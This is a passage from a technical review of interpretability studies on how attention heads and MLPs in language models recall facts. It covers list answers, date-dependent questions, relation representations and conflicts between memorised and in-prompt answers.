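*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to explain attention weights through pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. The researchers applied it to a French prompt asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "petit" (small). A limited set of heads turned "small" into "large" as they moved it. These heads attended to "petit" partly because of "opposite" features at the attending position. When the researchers inhibited those features, the model began to predict "petit" itself and synonyms such as "faible". Attention appears to apply the function in this example as well as move its argument. An antonym is not a fact about the world, but the result weakens the case that only MLPs apply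 functions.

### Telling the two accounts apart

Seeing "Poland" before "Warsaw" doesn't show which account is right, because attention might deliver both and "Poland" might simply score higher at first. A better test would insert the attention outputs from the Poland prompt into the France prompt while holding the MLP outputs at the last token to their values for France. If Warsaw became the top answer only when the MLP outputs were allowed to change, the MLPs would be doing the lookup. If Warsaw became the top answer even with those outputs fixed, either attention had carried Warsaw, or it had carried Poland and the MLPs' general push towards capitals had raised Warsaw's score enough.

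Comparing "France's capital is" with "France's official language is" would help to separate those two possibilities. One could decode only what the heads bring from "France", whose vector is the same in both prompts because it comes first. Under direct extraction, this part should favour Paris in the first prompt and French in the second. Under argument passing, it should stay about the same, and the difference should appear after the MLPs. A constant mixture of France, Paris and French would support neither account in its pure form and would look more like the output of the subject heads described by Chughtai and colleagues.

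The measure that Google DeepMind's team used for athletes' names would also work with a subject and a relation in place of the two names. It would test whether Texas and "capital" together raise the MLPs' contribution to the logit for "Austin" by more than the sum of their separate effects. The Dallas graph suggests that they do.

Both accounts can also be true of the same model. Geva and colleagues found that at least one attention layer ranked the answer first on 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, so the model may use argument passing on many of the others. Merullo and colleagues suggest that heads may copy the plain subject when earlier layers couldn't add the relevant fact to it, so that a later MLP has to produce the answer. Sorting prompts by whether the subject's vector already contained the answer would test this suggestion directly, but none of these studies did so.

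## What happens when a question has several correct answers?

Most of the evidence so far comes from questions with one correct answer, which cannot show whether attention writes every correct answer (claim 4). Questions that ask for a list can test this. When a model listing three cities in France is about to write "Paris", Lyon and Marseille are equally correct, so researchers can check whether their scores rise too. At the next step, the model should not repeat "Paris", even though Paris is still a French city.

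Yan and Jia describe two ways a model could list several French cities without repeating one. It could select a new city at each step, with some heads detecting that "Paris" is already in the list and directing later heads towards a different city. Or it could promote all the French cities at every step and then suppress those already listed. When the model produces the second city, the score for Paris should rise and then fall if the model promotes every city first, but should not rise again if it selects only a new one. They found mainly the rise and fall, and call this mechanism "promote-then-suppress".

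### How the study worked

Yan and Jia asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 their questions about cities, songs and films, and kept only the lists in which all three answers were correct. The table gives the average number of these lists over three wordings of each question.

| Question | Subjects | Llama, all correct | Mistral, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities in a country | 168 | 122 (73%) | 118 (70%) |
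| Songs by an artist | 2,077 | 276 (13%) | 221 (11%) |
| Films with an actor | 8,790 | 1,235 (14%) | 799 (9%) |

The low rates for songs and films are partly due to strict marking. "Mission: Impossible", for example, counted as wrong if the dataset had only "Mission: Impossible - Fallout".

They then cut each list off just before an answer and decoded what every attention layer and MLP added at the last token. They tracked the first token of the subject and of each of the three answers. The main results average the datasets with equal weight, so the dataset of about 120 countries counts as much as the dataset of a thousand actors.

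An earlier preprint by Yan and Jia used only one wording per model and dataset. The published version uses three, which makes the results more reliable, although its limitations section still mentions only one. All three wordings put the subject after the relation, as in "Name three cities located in France". As with "the capital of France is", naming the country first could make the pattern less clear.

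### The rise and fall of "Paris"

Both models have 32 layers, and the same sequence appears at each step of the list.

| Layers | Attention at the last token | MLPs at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | Raises the subject ("France") | Start to raise all three answers |
| Around 25 | Raises the answers slightly | Raise all three answers much more than attention does |
| From about 28 | Lowers the subject and the answers already given | Lower the answers already given |
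| Last few | Raises the answers, especially new ones | Raise the answers, especially new ones |

The MLPs provide the clearest evidence that a model promotes correct answers it is not about to give. When the model is choosing its third city, the MLPs still promote the two it has already listed, and they promote all three answers more strongly with each step.

Middle-layer attention looks more like argument passing, since it raises the logit of "France" far more than that of any city. When Yan and Jia blocked the last token's attention to the subject, the MLPs raised the logits of all three answers less, so they must use something that attention fetches from "France". This could be just the country's name, or it could include information about French cities in a form that doesn't raise their logits.

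In a separate experiment, Yan and Jia added noise to the subject's tokens, which disrupts the answer, and then restored parts of the network to their noise-free values. Restoring attention at the last token helped most in the middle layers. Restoring MLPs helped most in the early layers at the subject and in the late layers at the last token. The best restorations raised the answer's probability by about 0.55 or more. These results fit a sequence in which early MLPs enrich the subject, attention carries information from it, and late MLPs promote answers, but they can't show what that information contains.

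### How the model avoids repeating itself

In the late layers, attention to an answer already in the list lowers that answer's logit. The MLPs lower it further when this attention is intact, probably by amplifying a signal from the attention layers.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar mechanism in GPT-2 small. Given "All's fair in love and", early layers predict "love", which is already in the text. Head L10H7 then attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps make "war" the top prediction. When the researchers kept only this behaviour in the head's output, they preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. L10H7 is also one of the two heads that Lv and colleagues found to lower the logit of the country's name in questions about capitals.

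In copy suppression, the head attends to "love" because the model is already predicting "love". If lists work the same way, the model has to promote Paris at the second step, even though it has already given that answer, to find and suppress it. Yan and Jia cite copy suppression as a precedent, but they did not test whether a weaker prediction of Paris leads to weaker suppression.

Earlier answers also help the model find new ones. The MLPs promoted the cities not yet named more strongly when the last token could attend to "Paris" than when it could not. This effect was smaller than the effect of attending to the subject. Yan and Jia suggest that the model reuses work it did when choosing the earlier answer. The effect could also arise because "Paris" provides a second source of information about France, or because Paris and Lyon often occur together in text.

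Adding noise to the earlier answers disrupted the next answer about as much as adding noise to the subject did. But if the noise hides "Paris" in the list of earlier answers, the model may fail by writing "Paris" again, so this result does not show that the earlier answers and the subject matter equally for recall.

### Does late attention gather answers or reread them?

From about layer 28, attention from the last token to itself raises all three answers. It may only be amplifying what the MLPs wrote, because a token that attends to itself reads its own residual stream, and by layer 28 the MLPs have already been raising those answers there for several layers. So the result that looks like the best evidence that attention writes every correct answer is inconclusive.

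Suppose that a head attends to its own position and copies the stream $x_t$ at a reduced strength $\lambda$. Ignoring the normalisation at the head's input, its contribution to the logit of word $v$ is then

$$c_{h,t}(v) \approx \lambda\,\frac{u_v \cdot x_t}{\sigma}$$

The head would add $\lambda$ times the logit lens score that each word already had. With invented scores of 10 for Lyon, 8 for Paris, 7 for Marseille and 6 for "France", and $\lambda = 0.1$, it would add 1.0, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. All four scores would rise, and the leading answer's would rise most, even though the head had retrieved nothing.

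Yan and Jia observed that self-attention raised the subject as well as the answers, and that at each step it raised the answer due next more than the other two. A head that retrieved French cities would be less likely to raise "France". If attention were rereading the MLPs' output, it would also raise any wrong answers the MLPs had raised.

Larger models may contain heads of this kind. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. They found late heads that attend mostly to the last few tokens, and named them amplification heads because they hypothesized that these heads strengthen information already in the residual stream. They based this hypothesis on where the heads are and what they attend to, so rereading is plausible but unconfirmed.

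Blocking the last token's attention to itself gave inconclusive results. The late MLPs then promoted the answers more, which Yan and Jia attribute to compensation, but the MLPs also promoted the subject more. The increase was largest for the answer due next.

Normalisation could produce the same pattern even if no MLP changed its behaviour. If blocking attention reduced the final divisor $\sigma$ by 5%, an MLP output that had added 4 to Lyon and 3 to Paris would now add 4.21 and 3.16, so the stronger answer would gain more. When Rushing and Nanda zeroed one head in the small model Pythia-160M, the divisor fell on every token where the head mattered most. When they used a realistic replacement instead of zeros, it fell on about 91% of those tokens. This would affect the result for lists only if Yan and Jia used the divisor from the run with attention blocked, and they don't specify which divisor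 they used.

They also blocked self-attention in every layer, so the change in the late MLPs may originate much earlier than layer 28. A more direct test would subtract the middle MLPs' outputs only from what the late heads read at the last token. If the heads then stopped raising the scores of Lyon and Marseille, they had been reading from the MLPs' outputs; otherwise, they had another source.

Yan and Jia acknowledge that they can't separate recall from amplification, and that a model may store the same fact in several places and mix the two. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) also describe retrieval as redundant and distributed in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. If so, there may be no single layer where an answer first appears.

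### Cities are easier to see than songs

Attention to the subject promotes answers much more clearly for cities than for songs or films. The slight rise around layer 25 in the overall average may therefore come mostly from cities.

There may be a real difference in how attention handles a country's cities and a singer's songs. Elhelo and Geva found heads whose weights map countries to their capitals, and a capital is often among the first cities a model lists. The same heads could make those cities more likely outputs, while attention may have no comparable mapping from singers to songs.

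The measurement also favours cities, because the first token of a city's name often identifies it. Llama's three songs by Ed Sheeran were "Shape of You", "Thinking Out Loud" and "Photograph". A head could carry information about the second song without raising the logit of the common word "Thinking". For Meryl Streep, Llama listed *The Devil Wears Prada*, *The Iron Lady* and *Sophie's Choice*. At the second step, the film to avoid repeating and the film to name both start with "The", so that token's logit cannot show promotion and suppression separately. The weak result for films is therefore poor evidence that attention carries no information about them.

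### French cities, or any cities?

The study has no control set of wrong answers of the same type, so its finding that the MLPs promote all the correct answers could mean only that they promote cities. If they promote Paris, Lyon and Marseille, they may also promote Berlin and Seattle. Chughtai and colleagues found something similar in Pythia-2.8b, where the MLPs promoted many countries and favoured the right one less than others.

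The subject knockout provides a partial answer. When the last token could not attend to "France", the MLPs raised the logits of French cities less, so the promotion depends on the country and not just on the request for cities. But the MLPs might have raised Berlin's logit less as well. Yan and Jia also count any positive logit as promotion, without subtracting the vocabulary average, so some of each rise could be shared with unrelated words. This problem affects the suppression results less, because old and new answers move in opposite directions in the same layers.

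A good control set would include wrong answers closely associated with the subject, such as Brussels and Geneva for France, as well as less closely associated cities. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), the parts of a model that matter for correct answers also matter for wrong answers that come from such an association. The model might therefore use the same parts to promote Geneva as it does to promote Lyon. Yan and Jia kept only correct lists, so they left out the cases in which the model gave such a wrong answer.

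Yan and Jia could also have tracked more than the three answers in each list. The dataset contains at least ten cities for 154 of the 168 countries, which leaves at least seven correct cities for each of those countries that the model did not list. Scoring these would show whether the model also promotes correct answers beyond the ones it lists.

Longer lists help only a little. When Yan and Jia asked for five answers, each model gave more than 100 fully correct lists only for films (582 from Llama and 422 from Mistral). The fourth and fifth answers behaved like the first three. But these films, too, were only the ones that the model listed. With ten answers, neither model reached 100 correct lists for any type of question.

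### Do the same heads promote and suppress?

In an appendix to the preprint, Yan and Jia also tested whether recall and suppression are independent. They decoded each head's scores for the subject and the three answers and compared them with the scores of the other heads in the same layer. They counted a head as promoting a word if its score was more than one standard deviation above the average across the layer's heads, and as suppressing the word if its score was more than one standard deviation below. A head could count as doing both on the same prompt by promoting one of the four words and suppressing another.

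Most heads had fairly low rates of both promotion and suppression, but heads that promoted more often also suppressed more often. Yan and Jia conclude from this that the two tasks may not be independent.

However, a head that writes larger vectors would cross both thresholds more often. Suppose each head's four scores vary randomly and independently around the layer average. At least one score will exceed the upper threshold on about 9% of prompts if their spread is half of $\sigma_l$, and on about 77% if it is twice $\sigma_l$. The rates for the lower threshold will be the same, so promotion and suppression will correlate perfectly across heads even though neither is related to French cities.

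Including the subject adds to the problem, because a head that raises "Lyon" and lowers "France" counts as doing both jobs without suppressing any earlier answer. A more informative test would count how often a head raises a new answer while lowering an old one, and would compare heads with outputs of similar size. Copy suppression also suggests a different way that suppression could depend on promotion. Even if separate heads do the two jobs, suppression would depend on promotion if it starts only when the model is predicting an answer from the list.

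### When the right answer depends on the year

Some questions have a single correct answer only because the prompt includes a date. "The president of South Korea was" has several true completions, but adding "In 2004" at the start leaves one. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that matter for such questions but not for timeless facts, such as the colour of the inside of a fruit. They call these temporal heads.

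When the outputs of two attention heads in Llama-2-7B-chat (L15H0 and L18H3) were set to zero, the average probability of the right answer fell from 29.7% to 25.6% for facts tied to a date, but only from 61.8% to 61.7% for timeless facts. Much of the effect came from a few kinds of question. Questions about the most successful film of a year accounted for nearly half of the drop, with the probability falling from 23.1% to 9.4%. For questions about the size of an economy, the probability rose slightly. In Phi-3-mini, almost the whole drop came from questions about defence budgets.

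Without the temporal heads, Llama often ranked an answer that was right for a different year, such as an earlier president, above the correct one. The heads may help select among several candidate presidents, but this result can't confirm that, because Park and colleagues calculated probabilities only over a list of answers from the years they studied. Any probability the correct president lost had to go to another president. Comparing the other presidents' probabilities with those of politicians who never held the office would show whether those presidents were serious candidates.

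Park and colleagues could also correct the model's mistakes by strengthening a temporal head. They averaged L18H3's value vectors over prompts that the model answered correctly for a given year, then added the average to a prompt that it answered incorrectly. In one case, this changed the answer from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev. They added the average at the position of the year, which comes before the subject, and they think that temporal heads link the year to the subject. The subject's vector may therefore already favour the right president when the last token attends to it, in which case attention would not need to bring information about the other presidents to the prediction position.

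## Is the relation itself represented in what attention writes?

A head that raises the scores of Italy, Spain and Egypt may have written a list of countries, or it may have written only that the answer should be a country, which raises every name whose vector overlaps with that topic. Chughtai and colleagues' relation heads promote words for the type of answer, which favours the second reading, but word scores alone can't show which reading is correct.

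Suppose a head writes a list by adding up the unembedding vectors of all $N$ countries. If $g$ is the average of those vectors, the sum is $Ng$. A complete, evenly weighted list of countries therefore differs from the average country vector only in length.

But a representation of the relation can contain more than a list of candidate answers. "Has the capital" and "has the largest city" both take a city as the answer, so the same list would fit both, yet the model has to treat them differently. A better test is whether the vector has an effect on the model that a list of words would not.

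### Reading the relation from the heads

Popovič and Färber tested whether a simple classifier can recognise the relation from what the heads write. They used instruction-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 4 billion. They took the sentences from FewRel, a dataset that labels each sentence with the relation between two names in it.

In ordinary text, the words that express a relation may come after the answer, too late for the model to use them. Popovič and Färber therefore showed the model the whole sentence with both names blanked out and asked it to fill in the blanks. One sentence describes a woman as the wife of the actor Jackie Shroff and the mother of Tiger Shroff. For this sentence, they recorded the heads' outputs just before the model would write "Tiger".

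Their classifier is a linear probe, which gives each relation $r$ a score

$$\text{score}_r = b_r + \sum_m W_{r,m}\, x_m$$

where each $x_m$ is one number from one head's output. For each test, they drew five relations, trained the probe on five examples of each, and tried it on new sentences. They kept only the 3,000 numbers per relation that best separated its training examples from the rest. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table gives the range across the four models.

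| What the probe reads | Five examples per relation | One example per relation |
|---|---|---|
| Each head's output separately | 89.7–91.1% | 37.6–42.8% |
| The whole attention output | 75.1–86.8% | 58.6–65.9% |
| The subject token's part, by head | 64.6–65.3% | 28.4–29.5% |
| The subject token's part, summed over heads | 59.6–60.2% | 35.3–37.1% |

Keeping the heads separate helps when there are five examples of each relation, presumably because adding their outputs mixes the signals of different heads, but it hurts when there is only one. The selection step may explain the reversal. Treating the heads separately gives the probe many more numbers to choose from, so more meaningless ones pass by luck when examples are scarce. A meaningless number has a one in five chance of ranking the right example first when there is one example of each relation, but only a one in 53,130 chance of ranking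 the right five first when there are five of each.

The drop to about 60% suggests that much of the information about the relation reaches the prediction position from tokens other than the subject. Even the 60% need not come from the subject's name, because the model processes the blanked sentence before it writes the subject, so the subject's vector can already contain information about the relation. This can't happen in the Colosseum prompt, where the relation comes after the subject. However, the subject's share may also look too small, because Popovič and Färber used only the last token of the labelled subject, and the model sometimes seems to draw on another mention of the same thing.

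### Why some relations are easier to recognise

When the probe had to choose among 16 relations, its average precision fell to between 66.8% and 72.5%, depending on the model. Precision for a relation is how often the probe was right when it chose that relation. It tended to be lower for relations with more possible answers, as these results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama show.

| Relation | Distinct answers in Wikidata | Precision |
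|---|---|---|
| Constellation | 88 | 98.8% |
| Voice type | 96 | 94.2% |
| Crosses (as a bridge crosses a river) | 15,572 | 87.9% |
| Follows | 1,706,612 | 65.9% |
| Child | 1,216,423 | 47.3% |
| Part of | 576,931 | 40.5% |
| Spouse | 826,642 | 40.1% |

The number of answers may not be the cause. Popovič and Färber suggest that relations with many answers may be more generic and harder to recognise in a text, or that several relations between the same two things may overlap in the model's vectors. The choice of relations probably matters too. The 16 relations included "child", "spouse" and "mother", and sentences about families often express more than one of these. "Follows" has the most answers of all, but none of the other relations is as closely related to it, and the probe did better on it than on any of the three family relations.

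The pattern also fits both readings of the heads' outputs, because a list of the 88 constellation names and the message "the answer is a constellation" would be equally distinctive.

Some of the probe's success could come from particular words. For "crosses", it relied partly on the word "bridge", which often accompanies the relation without expressing it. Popovič and Färber found that only 5% to 8% of the probe's errors clearly fitted this kind of shortcut. However, nearly half of the evidence for its choices came from words typical of the chosen relation.

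A researcher may be able to read the relation out of a vector with a probe even if the later layers do not use the numbers the probe relies on. To show that the model uses a representation of the relation, one has to change that representation and measure the effect on the model's output.

### Moving a relation to another prompt

Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, tested whether a vector carries the relation without the subject by moving vectors between prompts in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. For example, one can take the last token's vector from a prompt about the capital of France and insert it into a prompt about the language of Japan. The model should then answer "Tokyo" if the vector carries only the relation, and "Paris" if it also carries the subject.

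They replaced the last token's vectors from the first layer up to a chosen layer. When the replacement ended between layers 9 and 17, the model gave the "Tokyo" type of answer in 82% to 91% of cases, depending on the relation, and the "Paris" type in 3% to 9%. When it ended after layer 17, the "Tokyo" type fell to 2% to 6% and the "Paris" type rose to 87% to 98%. So for several layers the last token carries the relation but almost no information about the subject, which matches the order that Geva and colleagues found by blocking attention.

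These vectors contain the outputs of MLPs as well as attention. But the prompts all end in the same word, as in "Given banana, the color of this fruit is", so information about the relation can reach the last token only through attention to earlier words. MLPs may then have changed how that information is represented.

The relation vector also worked when Wang and colleagues inserted it into prompts that contained only a subject, such as "Given Japan,". In Mistral and Llama-2-7B-chat, accuracy was usually close to that with the full question, but it was clearly lower when the relation was a star's constellation or a company's CEO.

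This evidence doesn't rule out the possibility that the moved vector encodes a list of candidate answers instead of the relation. If the vector simply raised the score of every capital, and later heads retrieved facts about Japan, the two effects could add up to give Tokyo the highest score.

### Does the vector do more than its list of words?

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) came closer to separating the two in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They used prompts that show a task through examples, such as several countries each followed by its capital. To find the heads in GPT-J that carry the task, they averaged each head's output over many such prompts and inserted the average into prompts whose examples had shuffled answers. They kept the ten heads that most raised the probability of the right answer across tasks. A task's function vector, $v_t$, is the sum of these heads' average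 outputs for that task, so it comes entirely from attention.

Adding this vector at layer 9 to a prompt without examples raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. (Both figures cover only questions that the model could answer when it saw ten examples.)

The vector for capitals decodes to "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", which looks like a list of answers. The ten heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, so an average over many prompts could contain traces of many capitals they had copied.

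Todd and colleagues tested whether the decoded words were enough by replacing the original vectors with new ones that decode to nearly the same probabilities, either for the top 100 words or for the whole vocabulary.

| Task | Original vector | Matches top 100 words | Matches all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| Word to its opposite | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
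| Capitalise a word | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

A vector built from the leading words reproduces much of the function vector's effect for capitals, but almost none of it for opposites and French translation. The function vector must therefore contain something that its leading words don't show. Oddly, matching the whole vocabulary worked less well for capitals than matching 100 words did. The results for capitals also varied by 15 to 19 percentage points between runs, so the exact figures are unreliable.

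Function vectors stopped working when Todd and colleagues added them in late layers. If the vector were just a list of capitals, it could still have raised their logits there, so the vector seems to act mainly by triggering computation in the layers that follow.

They also combined vectors from different tasks on lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They added the vector for naming the first country's capital to the vector for copying the last country, then subtracted the vector for copying the first country. The result made GPT-J name the last country's capital with 60% accuracy, compared with 15% for a vector extracted directly from that task. Naming the first country's capital and naming the last country's capital have the same possible answers, so a list of capitals couldn't explain the change from Rome to Paris. The same arithmetic failed for some other tasks, including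 opposites and translation.

The result is less secure in newer models. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) tested function vectors in Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. The vectors tended to work only when taken from the colons just before an answer, and on Gemma 3 they did not work at all in prompts without examples.

### From subject to answer in one linear step

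Another possibility is that the relation determines how the model transforms the subject. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximated everything between the subject's vector $s$ and the model's final vector by one linear map per relation:

$$\text{LRE}_r(s) = \beta W_r s + b_r$$

They calculated $W_r$ and $b_r$ from only eight examples, by measuring how small changes to the subject's vector affect the final vector. The factor $\beta$ corrects for the map's tendency to underestimate these effects. For 48% of the 47 relations they tried in GPT-J, the map gave the same first token as the model for most subjects. They also ran the map backwards. To make the model output that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they calculated what change to his vector should produce "guitar" and applied it. Such edits tended to succeed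 more often for relations where the map was more accurate (correlation 0.84).

For company CEOs, no linear method matched GPT-J's answers more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J named 69 of them correctly. Hernandez and colleagues suggest there may be too many possible names for a single layer to encode linearly. This resembles the pattern in Popovič and Färber's probes, although this map has to find the answer rather than recognise the relation.

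Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, rewrite the map in a way that brings it close to the additive account. If $f$ is the model's own computation, $s_i$ are the example subjects and $J_i$ is the effect of small changes to $s_i$, then

$$\beta W_r s + b_r = \operatorname{mean}_i\big[f(s_i)\big] + \beta\, \operatorname{mean}_i\big[J_i (s - s_i)\big]$$

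The first term is the average final vector for the examples and doesn't depend on the new subject. For capitals, it presumably favours capitals in general. The second term moves the result towards one of them. If $\beta$ is too small, the first term dominates and the map gives much the same answer for every subject.

Attention could produce such a map without writing the relation at all. If $W_{V,h}$ is the matrix that produces a head's value vectors, and one ignores normalisation and later layers, what the heads bring from the subject is

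$$\Big(\sum_h \mathrm{Attn}_h(t,s)\, W_{O,h} W_{V,h}\Big)\, s$$

For fixed attention weights, this is linear in $s$. A different relation could change the map just by changing which heads attend to the subject, as Niwa and colleagues observed. Hernandez and colleagues approximated attention and MLPs together, so we can't tell from their results how much of the map arises this way.

How well the map works also depends on the subject's vector. Rohweder and colleagues decoded that vector in OLMo-3-7B with the prompt "{} is known for", which names no relation. The higher the model's answers for a relation ranked in the decoded output, the better that relation's linear map tended to work (correlation 0.74 across 28 relations). The exceptions depended on the number of possible answers. The map did well on the gender of names, which has only two answers, and badly on people's fathers, where nearly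 every subject has a different answer.

Two other studies show that the subject's vector contains information that a map built from eight examples misses. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear maps on more data and found answers that Hernandez and colleagues' method had missed. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, trained a map from landmarks to countries on 50 examples and had the model write out the country's whole name instead of checking one token. The model's answer was exactly right 74% of the time. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a landmark's name made the name easier to recover but the country harder to recover.

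But these maps may not represent specific relations. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) trained maps for many relations and applied each one to the subjects of the others. Several maps were more than 70% accurate on relations they had not been trained on. A map from capital cities to countries and a map from foods to countries both seem to extract a general property, "country of". For these relations, the model may need little more than "the answer is a country", because the subject determines which country.

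### How attention and the MLPs share the work

In *Relation Also Knows* (AAAI 2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues added noise to the relation's tokens in prompts given to GPT-2 XL, such as "Marco Reus is a citizen of", then restored one layer's output at one token at a time. Restoring MLPs at the last relation token, which is also the prediction position, recovered 2.23 percentage points of the answer's probability on average. No other position recovered more than 0.06 points.

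They then decoded the vector at that token and measured what share of the top 50 words appeared on a list of 200 possible answers to the relation. The share rose until about layer 36 of 48, and it fell much more when they removed MLP outputs than when they removed attention outputs. This fits Chughtai and colleagues' finding that the MLPs promote many members of R, although those MLPs still depend on attention for information about the relation.

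*Relation Also Knows* also reports that the right answer rose in the ranking as this share rose (correlation 0.97 across layers). But both rise with depth, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. The right answer was missing from the list for 32% of the facts.

An editing experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers changed single facts, such as making Marco Reus British, by altering one MLP's weights. Edits made at the subject with an existing method called ROME spread to other facts about the same person, and the original answers to unrelated questions about that person stayed ahead of the new one in only 41.1% of cases. Edits made at the last relation token in layer 36 raised that figure to 86.9%, but they spread to other people's citizenship, where the original answer stayed ahead in 35.1% of cases, compared with 76.0% for ROME. The MLP at the prediction position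 evidently receives much the same input for different people when the relation is the same.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for single MLP neurons that respond to a relation whatever the subject, in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*. For each of 12 relations, they chose the 3,000 neurons in Llama-2 7B and 13B whose activity best distinguished prompts with that relation from other prompts. The 7B model has about 836,000 MLP neurons. Setting the chosen neurons to zero lowered accuracy on most relations, even for subjects that weren't used to choose them. Removing 3,000 random neurons had little effect.

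The number of neurons required varied widely across relations. Removing just 50 reduced accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, while removing 50,000 still left accuracy on people's occupations at about 20%. Liu and colleagues suggest that relations with fewer possible answers may depend on fewer neurons. That would be consistent with the probes, which also did best on constellations.

Removing one relation's neurons often harmed other relations. The sets for "father" and "mother" shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, and removing the "father" set made the model worse at naming mothers. Removing the neurons for an athlete's sport harmed answers about playing position, but removing the position neurons did not harm answers about sport, perhaps because the model has to identify the sport before it can name a position.

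Removing one relation's neurons sometimes improved answers about another. In the 7B model, accuracy on mothers improved after neurons for five of the other 11 relations were removed, and in both models, removing the CEO neurons slightly improved answers about company headquarters. Such neurons may have been promoting answers of the wrong kind, such as a person's name where the question asks for a city, but this is only a guess because Liu and colleagues didn't decode what the neurons write. They also tested just 50 facts per relation and reported changes relative to the original accuracy, so where that accuracy was low, one or two extra correct answers could look like a clear improvement.

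## What happens when the prompt suggests a rival answer?

A false statement in the prompt gives researchers a specific wrong answer to track. Yan and Jia had no wrong answers to compare with the right ones. In "The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is", Warsaw and London both belong to the relation set because both are capitals. The model learned the correct answer, Warsaw, in training, while London appears in the prompt. With prompts like this, the model often gives the wrong answer.

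### Warsaw or London?

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts. Each prompt stated a false capital and then asked for the country's capital. Pythia-1.4b answered with the memorised capital 43% of the time and the prompt's capital 26% of the time. Most of the other answers repeated the country's name, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda".

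The Pythia models' training text is public, so Yu and colleagues could count how often each name occurs in it. The model gave the memorised capital more often for countries that occur more often. It gave the false capital from the prompt less often when that city's name was common, so it repeated Beijing less often than Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, relied more on memory, starting with the countries mentioned most often.

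Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment on 31 models, some of them much newer. Larger models again tended to rely more on memory. The effect of the country's frequency was clear in 17 models but absent in the largest, Qwen3-32B. The prompt's wording also had a large effect. Qwen3-14B never favoured the memorised capital when the prompt used Yu and colleagues' question, but favoured it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". A candidate answer that the model never favours with one wording can therefore still be available to it.

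### Reversing one attention head

Yu and colleagues looked for the heads responsible by decoding each head's output and subtracting one city's score from the other's. They called a head that favoured Warsaw a memory head and one that favoured London an in-context head. They multiplied the value vectors of one memory head in Pythia-1.4b, L15H7, by −0.7. This raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and lowered the share of memorised answers from 43% to 4%.

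This shows that a single head can control the answer, but not that the head normally supplies Warsaw. Multiplying by −0.7 reverses the head's contribution instead of removing it, as multiplying by 0 would. The difference between the Warsaw and London scores also can't show whether the head raises Warsaw's score or lowers London's.

The model's answers suggest that the head works at least partly by making "London" less likely. Before the head was reversed, 7,961 answers began with "The capital of", the country's name and "is". Afterwards, 57,440 did, and 92% of those gave the false capital. Reversing the head seems to have made the model copy the prompt's first sentence, so the head may normally suppress copying.

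The opposite change was harder to produce, and strengthening L15H7 raised the share of memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. The head also seems specialised, since many of the words its weights promote are place names or nationalities. When Yu and colleagues applied the same changes to CounterFact, which covers more kinds of fact, both the memorised answer and the one from the prompt became less common.

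### Both answers gain strength

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 CounterFact prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model ranked the false answer above the true one in 96% of cases.

They applied the logit lens at the last token after each of the model's 12 layers. The average logits of both answers rose steadily, from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 at the end. The false answer began to pull ahead after the fifth layer. The logit for "Apple" therefore kept rising even as it fell behind, which could not be seen from the final output alone. Fouilhé and colleagues likewise found that, in all the model families they tested, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

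Some of the rise in "Apple" could be a side effect of copying "Google". A head that writes "Google" also raises "Apple" if the two words' vectors overlap, just as a head that writes the topic of countries raises individual country names. Ortu and colleagues found that the right answer won more often when the two words were similar in meaning. In Pythia-6.9B, it won almost 45% of the time for the most similar pairs, compared with 30% overall. Overlap could narrow the gap between "Google" and "Apple", but it would not normally put "Apple" ahead by itself.

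Attention contributed more than the MLPs to the false answer's lead, and a few heads made much of attention's contribution. For example, L9H6 and L9H9 together supplied 65% of layer 9's contribution. Both heads attend to "Google" in the first sentence and copy it.

### The fact wins when the copy loses

L10H7 and L11H10, the two suppressing heads that Lv and colleagues found, accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in the other direction. They also attend mainly to "Google", rather than attending to "iPhone" and retrieving "Apple". They lower the logit of "Google" by 1.13 and 1.05 on average and do not noticeably promote "Apple".

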